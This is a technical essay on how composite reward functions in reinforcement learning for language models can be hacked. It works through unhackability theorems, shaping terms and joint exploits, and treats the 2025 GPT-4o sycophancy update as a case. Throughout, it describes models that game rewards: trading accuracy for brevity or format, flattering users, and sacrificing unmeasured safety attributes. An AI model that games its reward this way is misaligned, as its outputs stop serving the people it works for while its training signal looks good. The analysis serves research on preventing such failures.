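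The method may well work. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, accuracy rose from 41.2% with a single reward model to 73.8%. But under the formula above, gaming the structure score still raises the reward, contrary to Paunova's argument that decomposition reduces reward hacking because correctness is evaluated independently. For example, with invented weights of 0.4 each on correctness and structure, a response with a correctness score of 0.2 can raise its content score from 0.20 to 0.44 just by improving its structure score from 0.3 to 0.9. The paper does not report testing for such an exploit.

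## When terms that are safe alone stay safe together

Skalse and colleagues call a reward term unhackable if the term and the true objective never rank two policies in the set under consideration in strictly opposite orders. If every term is unhackable against the same true objective, then so is any weighted sum of the terms with non-negative weights. This is the most general guarantee for composite rewards, and it does not require the terms to be orthogonal.

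The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the sum were hackable. Then there would be two policies with

$$\sum_k w_k J_k(\pi) < \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

The first inequality rearranges to $\sum_k w_k\,[J_k(\pi') - J_k(\pi)] > 0$. No weight is negative, so at least one of the bracketed differences is positive. That term ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, but the true objective ranks them in the opposite order, so the term is hackable, which contradicts the assumption.

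Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values each of three rooms at 1. One term gives a reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and bedroom, and another gives 1 each for the bedroom and kitchen. Both terms are unhackable if each policy always cleans the same set of rooms. Their sum gives 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 1 for the kitchen. At worst, it gives the same reward for cleaning only the bedroom as for cleaning both the attic and kitchen, and this tie remains however the terms are weighted. The terms don't have to be safe alone for their sum to be safe, since three terms that each reward cleaning a different room are all hackable, but their sum matches the owner's values exactly.

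The proof relies on the average of a sum being the sum of the averages, so it does not cover products or gates. For example, the two policies that illustrated additive independence tie on both correctness and brevity, but the product of the two scores averages 0.5 for the policy whose correct answers are short and 0 for the one whose correct answers are long. A product can therefore rank one policy above another when they tie on every term, and the terms do not guarantee that this ranking is correct.

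Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser definition, which counts a reversed ranking only if it costs more than some $\varepsilon$ in the true objective. The same proof goes through, and the sum keeps the tolerance of its terms however many there are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory from flawed rewards to flawed models of an environment, uses a tolerance that both gaps must exceed. Applied to reward terms, this version is less well behaved. Let $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and suppose a change of policy raises each of two terms by 0.04 and lowers the true objective by 0.06. Neither term counts as hackable on this pair, because 0.04 is within the tolerance, but their plain sum rises by 0.08 and does count. (Weights that add up to at most 1 prevent this.)

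### Why so few terms qualify

The robot's terms were unhackable only because the robot could not act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days. The attic-and-bedroom term gives this policy 0.9 on average, while the owner values the policy at 1.9. If the robot instead cleans only the bedroom every day, the term and the owner both give that policy 1, so the term ranks it higher even though the owner values it less.

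Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. If a policy set contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities), then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other rank all the policies in the same order. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same average. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem by comparing gradients. If the gradients of the two averages point in different directions at some policy in the open set, a small step from there raises one average and lowers the other. Unhackability therefore requires the gradients to point the same way wherever both are nonzero, which forces the same ranking everywhere.

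For one-response tasks, the averages are linear in the response probabilities, so having the same ranking means that

$$R_k(x,y) = a_k R^*(x,y) + b_k(x), \qquad a_k > 0$$

Each unhackable term equals the true objective up to a scale factor and an offset for the prompt, so adding such terms is safe. Two of them with scale factors $a_1$ and $a_2$ have within-prompt covariance $a_1 a_2 \mathrm{Var}(R^* \mid x)$. Wherever the policy's responses differ in true value, this covariance is positive and the correlation is 1. So with a rich policy set, two non-trivial terms cannot be both unhackable and orthogonal.

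Excluding bad or erratic policies does not help. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies within some margin of the best possible score and for nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still contain an open set.

A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so its policies do not fill an open set, and the result for open sets may not apply. On a computer with finite precision, its policies form a finite set. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem shows that there is always a non-trivial reward that is unhackable against the true one but does not rank the policies in exactly the same way. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its own negative and stops at the first point where a strict ranking becomes a tie. But the theorem shows only that some such reward exists, not that a brevity term a developer has already written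 is unhackable.

The second theorem also needed a correction, because it originally required only two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the policies' visit counts, which for one-response tasks are the response probabilities, must also not all lie on a single line. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong response, and three policies are right 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Any reward ranks them in that order, ranks them in reverse, or rates them all equal, so a non-trivial reward either agrees completely with the true one or is hackable. The paper calls the omission minor, and neither the first theorem nor the proof for sums depends on it.

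### Potential-based shaping terms

Some terms are safe because they leave the ranking of policies alone. In tasks with many steps, developers often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that such a reward preserves the optimal policy if it is the difference in some potential $\Phi$ between one state and the next:

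$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's average return shifts by the same constant. Two shaping terms with potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ add up to a shaping term with potential $\Phi_1+\Phi_2$, so a developer can add any number of them without changing which policies are best.

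If a coding agent is trained without discounting and the potential is the number of tests that currently pass, fixing a test adds 1 to the reward and breaking one subtracts 1. Breaking a test and then fixing it therefore yields no net reward. A term that rewarded fixes but did not penalize breakages would reward the agent for repeating this cycle forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to terms that lack the potential-based form.

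They also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this result depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, which later work weakened. The converse applies to terms that must work without further knowledge of the task. If the true objective is known, other additions can be harmless, such as a second copy of that objective.

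For language models that give a single response, potential-based shaping is safe but does nothing. The episode has one step, from the prompt to the end, so the bonus is $-\Phi(x)$ for every response to prompt $x$. GRPO removes this bonus by subtracting the group mean. The KL-regularised optimum does not change either, because the factor $e^{-\Phi(x)/\beta}$ cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Treating each token as a step changes which tokens receive credit, but without discounting the total is still $-\Phi(x)$. A brevity term cannot have this form because it gives different scores to different responses to the same prompt.

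If the developer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end, the total becomes $\Phi(x,y)-\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x,y)$ is the potential of the finished response. This total has the same risks as any ordinary reward term.

### When separately measured changes add up

Most reward terms are neither copies of the true objective nor constant for each prompt. For these, a developer can train on each term alone, measure the change in the true objective, and hope that training on all the terms together produces the sum of those changes. It does if the terms are independent and two other conditions hold.

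Fix a prompt. Let $\pi_k$ be the KL-regularised optimum for $w_k R_k$ alone, and let $\pi_+$ be the optimum for the weighted sum, with the same $\beta$. The conditions are:

- **(a)** Each response fixes its scores, and the scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$ are jointly independent under the reference policy.
- **(b)** Among the reference policy's responses with given scores, the expected true value is a sum of one function per term: $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R^* \mid r_1,\dots,r_K] = \sum_k g_k(r_k)$.
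- **(c)** Training reaches the optimum over all possible responses, both for the sum and in the single-term runs.

Then

$$J^*(\pi_+) - J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_k \big[J^*(\pi_k) - J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

To derive this, start from the form of the optimum, which (c) allows:

$$\pi_+(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\prod_k e^{w_k R_k(y)/\beta}$$

The multiplier depends on a response only through its scores. Training therefore changes how often each combination of scores occurs, but not the relative frequencies of responses that share the same scores, so the expected true value given the scores is still $\sum_k g_k(r_k)$.

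By (a), the reference probability of a combination is a product $\prod_k P_k(r_k)$. Multiplying by the exponentials gives another product, with factors proportional to $P_k(r_k)\,e^{w_k r_k/\beta}$. The scores therefore remain independent, and each has the same distribution as in its own single-term run. Each single-term run does not change the distributions of the other scores. So the average of $g_k$ changes by the same amount in the composite run as in run $k$, and does not change in the other single-term runs. Summing over the terms gives the result for each prompt, and therefore on average over prompts.

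Each single-term run has to use the same ratio $w_k/\beta$ as the composite, because a term that is harmless at a low weight may not be at a higher one. If a judge gives different scores when it grades the same response twice, condition (a) applies to its average score over gradings.

In an invented example, one term gives a reward of 1 for a confident tone and another gives 1 for bullet points, while the true objective is accuracy. In the reference policy, each feature appears independently in half the responses. Responses are right 80% of the time with neither feature, 70% with one, and 60% with both, so overall accuracy is 70%. If $w_k/\beta = \ln 4$ for both terms, training on either term alone raises its feature from 50% to 80% of responses and lowers accuracy to 67%. Training on the sum raises both features to 80% and lowers accuracy to 64%.

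With a tolerance of 5 points, each term is safe alone because it loses only 3. The composite fails because these losses add up to 6, even though all three conditions hold and the terms do not interact. A developer who wants to keep the composite's loss within 5 points can record the actual losses and add them up, or allow each of $K$ terms to lose at most $5/K$ points.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a sum keeps the tolerance of its terms, because that result requires each term to be unhackable across every pair of policies in the set, including the reference policy and the policy that the composite reaches. The tone term doesn't meet this requirement with a tolerance of 5 points, since it ranks the composite's policy above the reference policy despite the 6-point loss. A single-term run can miss this failure because it compares the reference policy with only one other policy,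 and this run never makes bullet points more common.

Condition (a) can fail if the two features tend to occur either together or apart. The next table shows both cases. Each feature still appears in half of the reference policy's responses, and the accuracies and weights are unchanged.

| Reference policy | Covariance | Loss from each term alone | Sum of separate losses | Loss from the composite |
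|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0 | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Both or neither in 80% of responses | +0.15 | 4.8 points | 9.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Exactly one in 80% of responses | −0.15 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |

Negative covariance between the features is the worrying case, because training on each one separately understates the damage. Training on confident tone alone lowers the share of responses with bullet points from 50% to 32%. Using fewer bullet points recovers some accuracy, which hides part of the damage from the tone. The composite rewards both features, so it loses the hidden benefit present in each separate run. If the tolerance were 3 points, the separate losses would add up to an acceptable 2.4, but the composite's loss would still exceed the limit.

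Condition (b) resembles additive independence, but it also depends on the model. Even if the designer's values are perfectly additive, two features may interact in how they affect accuracy, which can create a joint exploit that no single-term run would reveal. In the running example, (b) holds automatically because the true objective, correctness, is itself one of the terms, and brevity adds nothing once the correctness score is known. If brevity were also independent of correctness and training reached the optimum, adding it would not reduce accuracy. Adams and colleagues claim only that GRPO with a composite reward approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which is weaker than (c). Real runs can also miss the optimum because one term is easier to learn, or because normalisation changes the effective weights.

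### The Reward Decomposition Theorem

Adams and colleagues also offer a theorem that looks like a more direct guarantee. Their Reward Decomposition Theorem compares joint training, in which GRPO normalises the composite reward, with "decomposed" training, in which it normalises each term separately and then adds the results. Despite the name, decomposed training produces one policy from all the terms, so the theorem has no bearing on single-term runs. With groups of $G$ responses, the claimed bound is

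$$J_{\text{comp}}(\theta^*_{\text{joint}}) - J_{\text{comp}}(\theta^*_{\text{dec}}) \;\le\; \frac{K(K-1)}{2G}\sum_{k<k'} w_k w_{k'}\,\big|\mathrm{Cov}(R_k,R_{k'})\big| + \frac{K-1}{G}\,\sigma^2_{\text{norm}}$$

Here $J_{\text{comp}}$ is the composite training objective, and $\theta^*_{\text{joint}}$ and $\theta^*_{\text{dec}}$ are the weights that maximise the joint and decomposed objectives. Each term has a variance for the difference between its advantage and the composite's, and $\sigma^2_{\text{norm}}$ is the largest of these variances.

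Adams and colleagues conclude from this that decomposition is nearly optimal when the terms are roughly independent, because the covariances vanish, and also when the terms are highly aligned, even though the covariances are then large. These two conclusions do not fit together well. In their simulations, the gap between decomposed and joint training shrinks steadily as alignment rises. Decomposed training reaches 94.4% of the joint value at zero alignment and 99.8% at an alignment of 0.9, so decomposition does not do best at zero covariance.

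An alignment of 0.9 is also impossible under their own definition. Expanding the variance of the composite gives

$$\alpha = \frac12\left(1-\frac{\sum_k w_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\right) \le \frac{K-1}{2K}$$

so alignment is always below 1/2, and setting $K = 2$ gives the limit of 1/4 mentioned earlier. Yet the paper reports a rise from 0.05 to 0.71 during training with two terms, format and accuracy. The reported figures may be ordinary correlations, but they can't be values of $\alpha$ as defined.

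More seriously, the proof bounds the difference between the two objectives using a remainder $\Delta$ that is always zero. It defines $\Delta$ as the composite advantage minus the sum of the separately normalised advantages, each multiplied by $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the term and the composite within the group. These factors undo the separate normalisation, so the sum equals the composite advantage. But the decomposed objective multiplies each advantage by $w_k$ alone, and the missing factor $\sigma_k/\sigma$ makes the objectives differ.

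A small example shows that the gap can exceed the bound, if $J_{\text{comp}}$ is read as the average composite reward minus the KL penalty. Suppose response A scores 1 on the first term and 0 on the second, while response B scores 0 and 0.1. Both weights are 1, and the reference policy writes each response half the time. Normalising the terms separately gives them the same spread, so in any group that contains both responses, A's advantage on the first term cancels its disadvantage on the second. Decomposed training therefore leaves the policy unchanged, with an average composite reward of 0.55. Joint training moves the policy towards A and, if $\beta$ is small, brings the average close to 1. The gap is about 0.45 at any group size. The bound, measured at the reference policy, is about 0.25 for groups of 16 and falls towards zero as the groups grow.

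A repaired proof would still not show that a composite is safe, because the theorem compares the two policies on the reward used to train them, not on the true objective. If joint and decomposed training found the same exploit, the gap between the policies on that reward would be zero.

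## Exploits that appear only when terms are combined

When the conditions for adding up separate losses fail, training on all the terms together can cause harm that doesn't appear in training on any one term alone. A composite reward can also go wrong because its weights don't match what the designer values, or because its terms leave something out.

### Harm that depends on two features at once

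Suppose two features each appear independently in half of the reference policy's responses, and each feature has its own reward term, which adds 1 when the feature is present. A response is harmful exactly when it has both features or neither, so half of the responses are harmful before training. Training on the first term alone gives every response the first feature but leaves the second at 50%, so half of the responses are still harmful. Training on the second term alone also leaves half of them harmful. Training on both terms gives every response both features, which makes every response harmful.

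Checking the single-term runs at intermediate points would not help. If the features appear with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of harmful responses is

$$h = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = 1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2p_1p_2$$

With $p_2 = 0.5$, the harm rate is 0.5 whatever $p_1$ is. Single-term runs hide the harm this completely only at exactly one half. If both features start at 60%, harm starts at 52% and either single-term run raises it to 60%, which gives the developer some warning. If both start at 40%, harm also starts at 52%, but either single-term run lowers it to 40%. The developer would see two improvements, yet training on both terms would still raise harm to 100%.

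For any two independent yes/no features, the harm rate has the form $a + b_1p_1 + b_2p_2 + c\,p_1p_2$. The coefficient $c$ is the interaction: the harm rate with both features, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. If training changes the frequencies by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, then

$$\text{change under the composite} = \text{sum of the separate changes} + c\,\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

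In the agreement example $c = 2$ and each frequency rises by 0.5, which gives the missing 50 points.

Harm that needs both features is probably more common than harm that needs agreement. Imagine an assistant with one reward term for drawing on the user's private files and another for checking facts with a web search. Neither habit leaks anything by itself, but an assistant that does both may copy private details into a search query. Say each habit appears independently in 10% of the reference policy's responses, and half of the responses with both contain a leak. The leak rate is then 0.5%. Raising one habit to 90% brings it to 4.5%, which passes a tolerance of 5 points. Raising both brings it to 40.5%, although the separate changes add up to only 8 points. (If the developer tests each term in an environment that offers only the relevant tool, the single-term runs will show no leaks at all.)

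Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build this kind of interaction into a model of agents that use tools. They assume that some aspects of quality exist only for pairs of tools, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. With $T$ tools, the number of aspects is at least

$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact. For $\alpha = 0.2$, ten tools give 19 aspects and twenty give 58. They conclude that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than $T^2$, the share of quality that it covers falls towards zero. Their defence of the assumption is that $\alpha = 0$ would make combining tools pointless, which seems right, but the conclusion needs $\alpha$ to stay fixed as tools are added. If each tool interacts with at most five others, the number of pairs to check grows only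 in proportion to $T$, and a budget that grew at the same rate could keep up.

### A compromise that wins on the total

A patient asks a medical assistant about a headache. One reward term scores how specific the advice is, and another scores how reassuring it is. This invented example has four possible responses:

| Response | Specific | Reassuring | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists the warning signs that call for a doctor | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
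| B: comforts the patient and gives no advice | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| C: confidently names a harmless cause without good grounds | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| D: suggests asking a doctor | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Response C is the harmful one. Each term averages 0.19 and their product averages $0.10 \times 0.36 = 0.036$, so their covariance is $0.036 - 0.0361 = -0.0001$. Their correlation is about −0.0008, so most developers would call them orthogonal. A scores highest on the first term and B on the second, but C has the highest total reward, at 1.2 compared with 1 each for A and B.

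The next table gives C's share of responses at the KL-regularised optimum. By symmetry it is the same for either single-term run.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | C after training on one term | C after training on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 95% |

With $\beta = 0.05$, both single-term runs nearly eliminate the harmful response, and the composite makes it almost universal.

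Weaker training on one term does give a hint of C. As $\beta$ falls, a response's share grows while its score is above the policy's average and shrinks once the average passes it. C's share therefore rises until the average on the trained term reaches 0.6, peaks at about 16%, and then falls as A or B replaces it. A developer who tested only the strongly trained model would miss this.

The compromise fails because its terms are not independent, since a score of 1 on either one rules out any credit on the other. Their effects on harm are additive in the sense of condition (b) (a score of 0.6 on the first term counts as a harm of 1, and everything else as 0), unlike in the agreement example, where the terms were independent but their effects were not additive. The compromise wins only because no response scores 1 on both terms. If the terms had been independent with the same individual distributions,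 1.7% of the reference policy's responses would have done so, and the sum would have favoured those over C.

Adding terms to a composite reward makes it easier for a response that scores modestly on every term to beat one that excels on a single term. With $K$ equally weighted terms, a response that scores $c$ on all of them beats one that scores 1 on a single term and 0 on the rest whenever $c > 1/K$. With ten terms, any $c$ above 0.1 is enough. In practice, a response that excels on one term usually earns some credit on the others, which raises this threshold.

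### Wrong exchange rates

Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be amounts of two things the designer values equally, so the true objective is $V_1 + V_2$. The reward terms are $R_1 = 10V_1$ and $R_2 = V_2$, and each ranks policies perfectly for its own target. A policy that achieves $(V_1,V_2) = (1,0)$ gets a summed reward of 10 but is worth 1 to the designer, while a policy that achieves $(0,5)$ gets a summed reward of 5 and is worth 5.

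The guarantee for sums of unhackable terms does not apply here, because $R_1$ is unhackable only against $V_1$, not against the true objective. Whether a single-term run exposes the problem depends on what the developer measures. Suppose the reference policy achieves $(0.5, 2)$ and training on $R_1$ alone moves it to $(1,0)$. The run looks like a success if the developer checks only $V_1$, but the total has fallen from 2.5 to 1. GRPO ignores the scale of the reward, so under either measurement the run looks the same whether the term equals $V_1$ or $10V_1$. The developer therefore cannot learn the terms' relative scale from separate runs.

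Wrong weights cause harm only when they reverse a ranking that matters. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the reward gives 1 for each room cleaned. This reward is unhackable as long as each policy always cleans the same rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the reward still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the owner values the attic and bedroom at 2.5 together and the kitchen at 3.

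Early experiments also gave mixed results. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. Four of the rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly. Their summary table reports misalignment for one of these four, a traffic reward that penalized lane changes too lightly, and for four of the five rewards with other flaws.

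The table may understate the problem. It lists no misalignment for the Atari game, where the true reward combined survival with smooth movement and the training reward gave smoothness too little weight. Yet when Pan and colleagues trained for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the training reward kept rising. The table may reflect only their comparisons between models of different sizes. They also found hacking in cases where the training reward and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, so a high correlation between a composite and a trusted measure offers little reassurance. These experiments used small networks in simulators, so they are better evidence that hacking can happen than of how often it happens with language models.

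Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with equal reward weights on accuracy, format and length (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*). Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must have gained about 0.70 while accuracy lost 0.17, so accuracy would have needed more than four times the weight of each of the other terms for this change to lower the reward.

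Better weights might not have been enough, though. A response that was correct, well formatted and short would have earned 3, so even with equal weights the model was earning less than it could have. Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the secondary term delayed the collapse in their runs but didn't prevent it, and that a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another.

### Attributes that no term measures

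Getting every weight right does not help with things the reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a world that has $L$ attributes, all of which the designer values. Their assumptions are:

- The designer's utility $U$ is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute, so having more of one thing eventually means having less of another.
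- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The reward increases with each of the $J < L$ attributes it includes, and ignores the rest.
- The optimiser improves the world step by step and eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher. This happens even though the reward gives no direct credit for lowering the omitted attributes.

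They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Here are some invented points along a path where revenue equals engagement and diversity equals well-being:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True utility |
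|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first part of the optimisation helps, because the platform starts with little revenue and engagement and can increase both while giving up little. The last part does enough damage to outweigh that benefit. A developer who stopped the test at a reward of 10 would conclude that the two terms were an excellent proxy.

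Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two further conditions under which utility can eventually fall below any level. States that are both possible and reasonably good must form a closed and bounded set, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs typically ensure the first condition. In the recommender example, the damage stops at 14.1 because diversity is squared, so pushing it below zero would use up resources again.

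The missing attribute can also hide from single-term runs. Suppose a support assistant writes ten-sentence answers with three sentences of explanation, three of reassurance and four of warnings. One term gives full marks for five sentences of explanation, another gives full marks for five of reassurance, and an answer is safe if it keeps at least two sentences of warnings. Training on either term alone requires two more sentences of the rewarded kind. Even if both come out of the warnings, two warnings remain and the answer is safe. Training on both terms fills all ten sentences and leaves no warnings. (Full marks at five sentences is a departure from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which more is always better. In their recommender, training on revenue alone would end at a utility of 10, worse than training on both terms.)

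They suggest two remedies. One is to have the optimiser hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that it cannot raise the reward at their expense, but this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is for the designer to keep changing the reward. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources, and prove that rewarding the most sensitive attributes improves utility for small enough changes, if the optimiser wastes nothing. In the recommender example, an attribute with value $s_i$ has sensitivity $1/(2s_i)$. The sensitivities start at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so it is right to reward revenue and engagement at first. When every attribute reaches 5, all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and the designer should stop, but an optimiser with a fixed reward keeps increasing revenue and engagement.

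Wang and Huang reach a similar conclusion for an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort between qualities that the evaluation measures and qualities that it does not. They show that the unmeasured qualities get less effort than the designer would choose. They also claim, incorrectly, that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds the designer's weight for it. Suppose the designer gives three qualities a weight of 1 each, while the reward gives them weights of 5, 1.5 and 0. If behaviour responds half to the reward and half to the designer's values, and quality grows with the square root of effort, a budget of 3 splits into about 2.50, 0.43 and 0.07. The designer would have spent 1 on each. The second quality gets less than half of that, even though its reward weight exceeds the designer's, because the first quality's reward weight is much higher.

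Designers usually respond to a missing attribute by adding a term for it, and sometimes that works. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) added penalties for two known hacks in medical question answering, one of which was giving the answer without the required reasoning. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the penalties made those hacks rarer while accuracy remained good. This result covers only the two hacks the penalties targeted. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra shaping term also gives the policy something new to exploit.

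### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a process similar to testing reward terms one at a time. Developers test many small training changes independently, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

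OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the changes may have helped make the model sycophantic when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The post-mortem does not report how much each change contributed.

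The mechanism is at least plausible. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 lower for a flattering answer than for a candid one, the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta = 0.05$. Training then produces the flattering answer 0.2% of the time. Adding a term that is 0.2 higher for the flattering answer raises its share to 12%. A second term of the same size changes the flattering answer's net reward relative to the candid one from −0.1 to +0.1. Its share then rises to 88%, even though the reward terms are simply added together.

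However, only the user-feedback signal is clearly a reward term. Fresher data changes what the model learns from, and memory changes what it knows about the user during a conversation. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI had advertised the update as changing when the model saves memories, improving its technical skills and making it steer conversations more actively. In an earlier statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

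It is also uncertain whether the exploit was joint in the strict sense. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so an individual change could have looked beneficial while already making the model more sycophantic. Tests of the combined model missed the problem too, as offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises New York Times reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and was overruled when trials showed that users kept coming back.

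According to the same investigation, carried in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), one of the first signs of trouble came in March, when company leaders began receiving emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April changes may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency.

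## When the easier term takes over training

Training on brevity alone is unsafe, and adding a reward for correctness does not reliably fix this, even though a model that stops solving problems loses the correctness point. Li and colleagues prove that this protection fails in a simple model of training, and it also failed in most of their runs on real language models. It fails because brevity is easier to achieve. A model can always stop writing, but it can try to be correct and still get the answer wrong.

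### Three actions and two terms

The simple model has a single prompt and a policy that picks one of three actions. A primary term, such as correctness, and an auxiliary term, such as brevity, each pay 0 or 1. Two parameters set the odds. The compatibility $q$ is the chance that a response earns both terms at once. The success rate $s$ is the chance that an attempt at correctness succeeds when it doesn't earn both. (Li and colleagues write $\eta$ and $\rho$ for these.)

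- Giving up earns nothing.
- Going for brevity always earns the brevity point, and also earns correctness with probability $q$.
- Going for correctness earns both points with probability $q$, correctness alone with probability $(1-q)s$, and otherwise nothing.

Their main example has $q = 0.1$ and $s = 0.9$, so correctness is not even hard to get:

| Action | Starting probability | Both | Correct only | Brief only | Neither | Average sum |
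|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go for brevity | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Go for correctness | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

Going for correctness gives a right answer 91% of the time and going for brevity only 10% of the time, yet going for brevity has the higher average reward. For the plain sum, the gap is

$$(1+q) - \big[2q + (1-q)s\big] = (1-q)(1-s)$$

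which is positive whenever $q$ and $s$ are both below 1. The fault therefore lies in the objective. A better optimiser would only get to the wrong action sooner.

Li and colleagues' first theorem extends this beyond the plain sum to symmetric combining rules, where swapping the two scores leaves the composite unchanged. The theorem also requires that the composite never falls when a term rises and is higher for one point than for none. Under these conditions, if $q$ and $s$ are below 1, GRPO's average dynamics, which replace each random update with its expected value, drive the probability of aiming for brevity to 1. This holds from any starting policy with finite logits, for any step size and any group size of at least two.

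The core of the proof compares the two actions under the same random draws. With probability $q$, both actions earn both points. The rest of the time, going for brevity earns exactly one point, while going for correctness earns one point with probability $s$ and none otherwise. So going for brevity never earns less and sometimes earns more. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so going for brevity also has the higher average advantage, whatever the other responses in the group are.

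Training improves correctness at first, even though going for brevity is easier. In the exact policy gradient, each action's logit changes in proportion to the action's probability times the gap between its average reward and the policy's. The policy's average reward starts at 0.51. The initial change is therefore proportional to $0.45 \times 0.50 = 0.225$ for going for correctness and $0.05 \times 0.59 = 0.030$ for going for brevity. Correctness gets the larger increase because the policy chooses it nine times as often. But once the probability of giving up is close to zero, the policy's average reward rises above 1.01, the average for going for correctness, and the logit for that action starts to fall.

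This reversal can take a long time. With groups of eight and a step size of 0.1, the average GRPO dynamics take 10,235 updates to raise the probability of going for brevity to 99%. Starting from a different policy with $q = 0.8$ and $s = 0.5$, they take about a million. The theorem predicts where training ends up, but not whether a run of ordinary length will get there. The gap is much larger on hard problems. With $q = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, it is 0.81 instead of 0.09.

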